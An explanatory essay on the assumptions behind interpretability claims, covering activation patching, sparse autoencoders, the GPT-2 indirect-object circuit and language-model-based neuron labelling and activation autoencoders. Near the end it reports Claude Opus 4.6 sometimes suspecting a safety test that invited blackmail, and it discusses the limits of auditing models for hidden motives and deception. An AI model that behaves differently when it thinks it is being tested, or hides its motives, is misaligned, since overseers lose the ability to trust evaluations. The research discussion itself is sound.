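# How Interpretability Claims Are Justified When They Rest on Untested Assumptions

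## What researchers measure inside a network and what they assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what the finished weights compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the resulting distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers try to close this gap by making claims about parts of a network, for example that one component detects repeated names or that a certain pattern of numbers stands for a certain concept.

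Researchers infer what a part of a network represents or does from measurements, usually of the numbers the network computes on chosen inputs or of how its output changes when they interfere with it. This inference relies on assumptions about the network (for instance, that its concepts take a particular mathematical form) and about the method (for instance, that switching off one part leaves the others working as before). Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, but many remain untested, and they disagree about how much to trust a claim that rests on untested assumptions and about how much testing is enough.

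### Activations, heads and layers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. A list of *n* numbers marks a point in a space of *n* dimensions, so researchers speak of activation space and of directions in it.

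A transformer layer contains two main kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier token a weight, then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the token's weight is large. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Both heads and MLPs read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

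### Probes, patching and circuits

The probe is the oldest of the common tools. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's grammatical category, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues say this work peaked in 2016–2019 and warn that researchers need to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. A network may carry information that doesn't affect its output, and researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it does.

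Activation patching is the standard intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same network. The first run uses a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores the activations. A second run uses a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The third repeats the corrupted prompt, except that the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run. If "Paris" comes back, that component presumably matters for the answer. Researchers often score the effect by the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

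$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 that it did nothing.

A related procedure, ablation, aims to remove a component's contribution. Later layers still require an input, so the researcher has to replace the component's output with zero, its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), its value on a different prompt (resample ablation), or noise.

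Researchers use these tools to look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that they claim carry out a particular task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that a circuit cannot be run on its own, because its components still take inputs from components outside it. The researcher has to choose replacement values for everything outside the circuit before it has an output. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely that output matches the whole network's.

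### Features and sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are parts of a network's architecture, and the concepts the network has learned may not correspond to individual heads or neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are properties of the input that they take the network to represent. They usually adopt the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption, under which features correspond to directions in activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

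The linear representation hypothesis can mean several different things. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits it into linear representation (features enter the activation as a sum) and linear accessibility (a linear readout can recover them). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

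Superposition is a further hypothesis that would explain polysemantic neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but only conjectured that it occurs in real ones.

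If superposition occurs, one would like to undo it, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network meant to do so. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, encodes it as a longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $m$ numbers, and decodes that list into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original:

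$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero, and the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are what the autoencoder learns. Usually $m$ is far larger than $n$. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ states how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. Training minimises

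$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values of the entries of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, which pushes most of them to zero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that this sum is a proxy for the number of active features, which gradient-based training cannot minimise directly. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

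Neither term in the loss depends on meaning or on what the later layers do with $\mathbf{x}$. A low loss shows that a few directions at a time can rebuild the activations. Calling those directions the network's own features requires four further conditions, which Lin and Liu (2026) list in *Position*: the autoencoder has recovered the network's true set of directions rather than an arbitrary alternative, the features do not break down into simpler ones, each feature stands for a single concept, and no causally relevant feature is missing.

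### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied circuit claim about a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary". The researchers generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

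The task can be solved by listing the names so far, removing any that appears twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does something very similar. They found the heads responsible by working backwards from the output, mainly with a refinement of activation patching that they called path patching. For each prompt, they made a counterpart from the same template with three unrelated names, so that it had no correct answer. They ran the network on the original prompt but replaced one head's activation with its value from the counterpart, only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination. Then they recomputed everything downstream and recorded how far the logit difference fell.

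With the logits as destination, the researchers identified three heads, which they called Name Movers because they attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They then used path patching to find which heads steer the Name Movers' attention. They found four, the S-Inhibition heads, which turn that attention away from the repeated name (the subject, S). Tracing back one more step, they found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit, as originally reported, has 26 heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Later accounts give other figures (Lin and Liu write of 10 patched heads).

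To test the circuit, the team mean-ablated every attention head outside it, using averages over the three-name prompts, and left the MLPs untouched. The logit difference fell by 0.46, which is 13% of the original 3.56. This is why the circuit is usually reported as 87% faithful.

### From a changed output to a head with a role

Several claims of increasing strength lie between "the output changed" and "this is how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects", and each needs a further assumption.

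| Claim | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| The output changed | The score captures the behaviour in question |
| This head matters | The patch alters only this head's contribution, and no idle part wakes up to replace it |
| This head has this role | What the head does in the tests is what it does in the task |
| These heads form the whole mechanism | The search missed no causal pathway, and ablation silences the rest without distorting what remains |
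| The mechanism holds on other inputs | The tested prompts represent the task |

Even the weakest claim depends on the choice of score. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and the logit difference doesn't measure how the remaining probability is spread over words other than the two names. Scoring by probability can also miss parts of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping names, they detected both of the circuit's heads that lower the right name's score using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

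Which heads appear to matter depends a good deal on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping names with adding random noise to the token's initial representation, and for any given score the two methods picked out different sets of heads. When they patched one head at a time, neither method found more than one of the three Name Movers. Under noise, one early head that signals repeated names even appeared to harm performance, although the original study gives good reason to think it helps. Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Still, every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, so the method's errors here were mostly failures to detect heads in that circuit.

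Ablation can also miss heads that matter because other heads compensate for their removal. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once in the original study, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little for this task had taken over the copying. They named the eight strongest of these Backup Name Movers and included them in the circuit, guessing that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. A small effect under ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head contributes nothing, and structure found through ablation may not contribute in the intact network.

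The evidence for a head's role is stronger for some heads than for others. It is good for the Name Movers. They give the right name an average attention of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit (the correlation is above 0.81). To test these heads without relying on the attention pattern, Wang and colleagues fed the internal representation of a name through the head's output weights, as if the head had attended to it perfectly, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the heads that detect repetition is thinner, and the researchers list checks on the weights that they skipped for lack of time. They also found that induction heads, which earlier work had described as continuing repeated sequences, supplied information about position instead,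 and they did not establish how. A head's role on one task is thus weak evidence about its role on another. Claims about directions inside a component can also be wrong because of the subspace patching illusion, in which a patch changes the output through a direction that the behaviour may not normally depend on.

### Whether the heads form the whole mechanism

Faithfulness alone cannot establish that a circuit is complete, for a reason that Wang and colleagues set out with a toy case. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and have missed half the mechanism. The remedy is to damage the circuit $C$ and the full network $M$ in the same way and see whether they still agree. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, with $F$ the average logit difference,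 the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. It was small when the team chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for damaging sets one head at a time, they found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. The circuit failed the hardest test that its own discoverers put to it, and they reported as much. They also reported that a smaller circuit, without the Backup heads and without the heads that lower the right name's score, was about as faithful as the full one. Moreover, with all MLPs after the first knocked out the network could no longer do the task, so the circuit is at best the whole of the attention heads' share in it.

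Shi and colleagues later used three strict statistical tests on six published circuits to check whether the circuit and the full network outperform each other equally often, whether removing the circuit removes all task-relevant information from the network, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by compiling a known program passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and removing about a fifth of its connections had little effect on its faithfulness. Yet it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. Its heads are clearly involved in the task, even if other parts of the network are too.

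The size of the mechanism also depends on what researchers ask. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from a second prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer with a success rate above 0.9. In GPT-2 small, they found that three heads were enough. This doesn't contradict the earlier count of 26, since a few heads may be enough to redirect an answer that many more help produce. Two heads were enough in five models that had the same architecture and differed only in their random seed, although all of them did the task about equally well.

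The 87% figure also depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to put in, and whether to ablate at every token position or only at those the circuit leaves out. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues re-ran the test on the indirect-object circuit, scores were substantially higher when they ablated connections instead of components, and lower when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations put the circuit above 100%, meaning that it scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full network did. Others put it below 0%, meaning that it scored the wrong name higher. Ablating specific connections at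 specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%.

Even the arithmetic mattered. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first and then taken the percentage; the alternative is to take a percentage for every prompt and then average:

$$100 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[LD_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[LD_{\text{network}}]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{network}}}\right]$$

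The second gave substantially higher figures. This difference is easy to overinterpret, because the ratio becomes extremely large on any prompt where the network's own logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues saw outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores, which excludes those outliers, still covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

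Miller and colleagues explained part of this sensitivity using a tiny compiled transformer whose program they knew. One connection in it carries only information about token position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so the connection appears not to be part of the circuit. Replacing it with zero breaks the program, so the connection has to be included. Both results are correct, but the two methods test different things. Similarly, zero ablation in GPT-2 small tests for the components that make the model predict a name at all, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. The 87% is a score on this narrower task. This difference doesn't explain all of the variation, however, because faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts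 used to compute the averages, which doesn't change what is being tested.

In the more than two years since those findings, researchers have not settled on a standard. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing a component with the constant that least harms the network's predictions, and obtained smaller circuits with lower loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still validates its circuits by mean ablation, while conceding that this is weaker than causal scrubbing, which would have been much harder for its circuits to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaces the logit difference with a measure that compares the full probability distributions. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of equal size, and all 75 outperformed the random ones.

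Better ablation would not remove every source of instability. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the importance of a connection in GPT-2 small varies from one indirect-object prompt to the next even under exact causal measurement, so searches over different finite samples will select somewhat different connections. The paper acknowledges that a stable core of connections may exist despite this variation, since its measure counts trivial and vital connections alike. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a search method that finds more consistent circuits across samples at comparable faithfulness, which suggests that the earlier algorithms caused some of the instability.

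### Whether the mechanism holds on other prompts

If GPT-2 small works by excluding repeated names, it should fail on a prompt in which both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name ("Mary had a good day"), and the network ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. This difference supports the account, which predicted the weakness. But the account also implies that excluding both names would leave the network with no name to output, and it still favoured the right one most of the time.

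In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) followed up by running the isolated circuit on such prompts, which Wang and colleagues had not done.

| Prompt | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
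| Right name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit performed almost as well on prompts that repeat both names, which should have been impossible for it, and it did better than the full network. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. To isolate the circuit, the experimenter ablates every path into the repetition-detecting heads except the one from the second mention of the subject. Those heads can then detect only the repetition of the wrong name, so the circuit always suppresses that name. In the intact network, one of the S-Inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. The original prompts could not have revealed the artefact because they repeat only one name.

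In the same study, however, the researchers searched for new circuits on the new prompts and recovered all the heads of the original circuit, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common and some added connections from the extra tokens. The circuit's components therefore carried over, but the three-step procedure meant to explain how they work together did not carry over as stated.

Automated searches give less reason to be confident about which components belong to a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method found a circuit in GPT-2 using indirect-object prompts with two people. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on those prompts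 and −0.62 on prompts with three people.

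## Why a chain of supporting claims may not end

The 87% faithfulness score supports the indirect-object circuit only if mean ablation is a fair test of it. Miller and colleagues studied ablation in a tiny compiled transformer, and their findings apply to GPT-2 small only if it responds in a similar way. A critic can ask for evidence of that similarity, and then for evidence that the method used to measure it was reliable. Philosophers call this a regress of justification, a chain in which each supporting claim needs another claim to support it.

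### The sceptical argument and three replies

Ancient sceptics argued that such a chain can never adequately support a claim. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic of about the second century CE, recorded a version of the argument that the biographer Diogenes Laertius credited to a philosopher named Agrippa. When someone gives a reason for a claim, the reason is itself a claim, so a sceptic can ask what supports it, and can ask again after every answer. Either the chain stops at a claim with no support, or it returns to an earlier claim, or it goes on for ever. The sceptic holds that an unsupported claim is a mere assumption, that no claim can support itself, and that nobody can complete an endless series, and concludes that no claim has adequate support.

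Foundationalists reply that a chain may stop, because some claims don't need support from other claims. Their usual candidates are reports of direct observation and simple truths of logic. The closest equivalent in interpretability is a recorded measurement, such as a logit difference that fell by 0.46 when researchers ablated certain heads. Hardly anyone would dispute such a record, but it supports little by itself. Getting from it to a claim about a mechanism requires assumptions that nobody has observed to be true.

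Coherentists hold that claims can support one another, like the answers in a crossword, rather than forming a line in which each rests on the next. A probe, a patching experiment and an inspection of the weights may each be doubtful alone but still make a claim more credible if they agree. The standard objection is that a set of claims can be coherent and false, as in a novel. Findings may likewise agree because they share a hidden error.

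Infinitists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Peter Klein, accept that the chain of reasons never ends. They require only that a further reason be available whenever somebody raises a doubt, so nobody has to recite an infinite series. Critics answer that if each reason gets all its support from the next, a longer chain doesn't explain where the support came from. A research field could adopt infinitism as a policy of treating no check as the last one, but that policy wouldn't determine when to act on a claim.

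### When a regress does harm

Some regresses are harmless. If it is true that GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, then it is true that this is true, and so on without end. Each step follows from the one before, and the number of heads doesn't depend on any of them. A regress is harmful when each step depends on the next. If everyone who wants to lend money must first borrow it from someone else, no loan is ever made, even if the line of lenders is endless.

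The regress of justification can be harmless or vicious, depending on what a claim requires of the assumptions that support it. A patching experiment isolates a head if the patch altered only that head's contribution, whether or not anybody has confirmed that it did. If good evidence requires only this kind of reliability, the regress is harmless, because a researcher can have good evidence without checking every assumption behind it. If a result counts as evidence only after someone has verified all those assumptions, the regress is vicious, because nobody can obtain a first piece of evidence.

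Other people have to rely on interpretability results in practice, so it isn't enough for a method to happen to be reliable. A company deciding whether to release a model needs some reason to think the method is reliable, though it may not need a further reason to support each reason it has. Claims further down the chain may also matter less and less, and a probability calculation can make this precise.

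### The experimenter's regress

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a circle that involves instruments. The physicist Joseph Weber had reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, and other groups built detectors in the 1970s and found nothing. Whether they had shown Weber to be wrong depended on whether their detectors worked. A working detector is one that gives the right result, but nobody knew whether the right result was "waves" or "no waves", and the only way to find out was to use a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. (Makers of early thermometers had faced a similar circle, having no known temperatures to check them against.)

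The circle breaks when there is another way to tell that an instrument works. Collins contrasted the gravitational-wave detectors with a type of laser that could vaporise concrete. A builder whose laser did so needed no further proof that it worked. Weber's critics tried to create a comparable test by feeding artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors, and their method of analysis picked out the pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins concluded that evidence and logic alone had not settled the dispute, and that social processes among physicists had ended it. The philosopher Allan Franklin argued instead that the critics had won on the evidence. That evidence included a blunder by Weber, who had reported matching signals from recordings made more than four hours apart.

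A researcher who trains an SAE on a commercial language model has Collins's problem. A good SAE recovers the features the model uses, but the researcher can identify those features only with SAEs and similar tools. The usual temptation is to keep the SAEs whose features look sensible and discard the others. This tests SAEs against the researcher's expectations, so if the model represents things in an unfamiliar way, the researcher would discard an SAE that recovers its features correctly.

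### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction *P* from a hypothesis *H*, the physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, logic permits only the conclusion that at least one of them is false:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow P, \quad \neg P \quad \Rightarrow \quad \neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n$$

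In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's law of gravity, attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's law.

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE direction that is active on requests for dangerous information and labels it "dangerous request". The researcher predicts that subtracting this direction from the activations will make the model refuse such requests less often, but the refusal rate doesn't change. At least four things could be at fault, and every test that might separate them relies on its own assumption.

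| Suspect | What may have gone wrong | A possible test | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE | The direction is an artefact, or a fragment of a broader one | Train another SAE with a different size or random seed | The two SAEs don't share the error |
| The label | The direction responds to alarming words, whatever the request | Try harmless requests that use the same words | The new prompts differ only in danger |
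| Linearity | The model stores danger in a form that no single direction captures | Train a nonlinear probe | The model uses the information the probe reads |
| The concept | The model sorts requests by some property other than danger | Look for a property that predicts refusals better | The researcher can think of it |

The intervention may also have been too weak, or other components may have compensated for it, as the Backup Name Movers did in GPT-2 small. With so many possible explanations, a researcher who wants to keep the label can always attribute the result to something other than a wrong label.

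The word "feature" makes it harder to see what a researcher is blaming when a test fails. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the input property it represents. They also describe a case of Duhem's problem. A researcher's choices when training an SAE affect how many features it produces and how finely it divides them, an effect known as feature splitting. Researchers often treat this as a defect of SAEs because they assume that the network has a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues reply that this assumption may be wrong instead.

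### Language models that label neurons

Checking labels by hand is slow, and there are too many to check this way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that SAEs for a model as large as Llama 3.1 70b could easily produce hundreds of millions of directions to explain. Researchers have therefore given the work to other language models, which creates a regress that can be traced step by step.

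Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the 20 excerpts that activated it most strongly, along with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote a label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the label and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

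According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of the 307,200 labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, each one accounted for most of what strongly activates its neuron.

Bills and colleagues did check the scorer. They compared the correlation score with a more demanding one, for which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2 XL's predictions moved:

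$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

$m(x)$ stands for the model's output probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ for the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ for the neuron's average activation. JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence, here averaged over token positions) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the simulated values left the predictions unchanged, and a score of 0 means they did no better than always using the average activation. The researchers found that correlation was a reasonable substitute for this compute-intensive measure. They also confirmed that people tend to prefer labels with high scores, and found that the simulator was still worse than human simulators.

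These checks assume that the chosen excerpts are typical of the neuron's behaviour and that GPT-4 understands a label as a human reader would. A label also describes only the inputs that activate a neuron, not the neuron's effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) added another link by auditing 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. The neurons activated on 64% of the examples that their labels covered. For example, a neuron labelled "days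 of the week" did not activate on "Thursday". The labels covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can score well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does, so the mistake will almost never affect the score. Among the audited labels, GPT-4's score was slightly negatively correlated (−0.1) with accuracy. This is limited evidence against the score, since every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

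The team also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their labels implied. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a neuron labelled as representing years with its value from a prompt about another year. They found no evidence that such neurons control the answer. This is Duhem's problem again, because the fault could lie in the labels or in the choice to label single neurons. Probes trained on 16 neurons with similar labels predicted which text fitted a label with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.73, but probes on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. The information therefore seems to be spread across many neurons.

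GPT-3.5 wrote and sorted the audit's examples, so its work had to be checked too. Huang and colleagues read the examples themselves, judged over 95% of them valid and removed the rest. Some of the errors came from vague labels, and they remark that explanations often need explanations of their own. Readers can disagree, for instance, about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003.

### Language models that describe activations

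Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, now uses a method in which language models describe whole activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor come close. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

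$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

A reconstructor that always output the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Untrained verbalizers produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the input text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style. An NLA's descriptions are therefore shaped by one model's guesses about another, and the researchers concede that the summaries introduce "unknown biases".

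Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLAs in many ways, and each check relies on something further.

| Check | Result | What the check presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a grader model to recover known facts from the descriptions | Scores rose during training | The grader reads the descriptions correctly |
| Compare the descriptions with SAE features | Generally strong agreement | The SAE features are sound |
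| Paraphrase the text or translate it into French | FVE fell only slightly | A hidden code would not survive rewording |
| Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steer the model with the difference | The model's rhyme changed about half the time | The edit acts on a plan to rhyme |

The researchers' best evidence came from outside these models, in faulty training data that existed whether or not the NLA was accurate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model switched language. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

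Such confirmation is harder to get when the NLA's output concerns what a model believes. The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. They had a grader model read the descriptions for signs of this, and two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader reads descriptions as people do, but not that the descriptions are true of Opus 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's "true belief", so they varied conditions that ought to affect it. For example, signs of awareness became rarer when they made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards awareness.

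Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an internal state that registered only how artificial a prompt looks would have responded the same way. They argue more broadly that reconstruction rewards text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text explains it. For example, in the description "this state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second half could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't move the estimate away from the real activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld show that the training gives little reason to believe the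 claims about a model's reasoning, though not that those claims are false. They also show that independent checks are scarcest for hidden motives and deception, which auditors most want to find.

In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Unexpectedly, the NLA measured less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly. The researchers attributed the gap to their sampling, which covered only 50 tokens of a very long response. However, descriptions of tokens right next to the open statements didn't mention awareness either, so the NLA itself could still be the cause.

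Later work has used additional models as judges. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and had a language model compare each claim with the source text. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported, and the share had grown as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using a different judge on Claude models, had found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues required their judge to quote the source for every claim it marked as supported or contradicted, so a person can check those verdicts. But comparing a claim with the source text can't establish what an activation contains. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* declines to call even a wildly implausible description false, because it might conceivably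 be true of the underlying computation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a way to settle one kind of claim by experiment. They gave the model Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to see whether the mark had misled it. A judge model then used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had misled Qwen3-8B, and the researchers compared its verdict with the experimental result. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, although reconstruction kept improving.

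Bazzani and Mossing also used a judge model during training to reward true claims and penalise false ones. A short period of this training made the descriptions more accurate, but a long one made them vague and full of hedges. A high score from that judge would then be little evidence of how informative a description was, and checking informativeness would take another judge.

All these researchers stopped somewhere, whether at sentences they had read themselves, a set of faulty training data, or a question asked again without its hint. In the wider debate, there are five candidates for a proper stopping point. A chain might end at an assumption the researcher states openly, a test on a network whose workings are already known, the agreement of separate findings, practical success, or a proof or design that guarantees the assumption. People who hold the five views disagree about which of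 these may end a chain, and why.

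## The view that assumptions should be stated and claims limited to what they support

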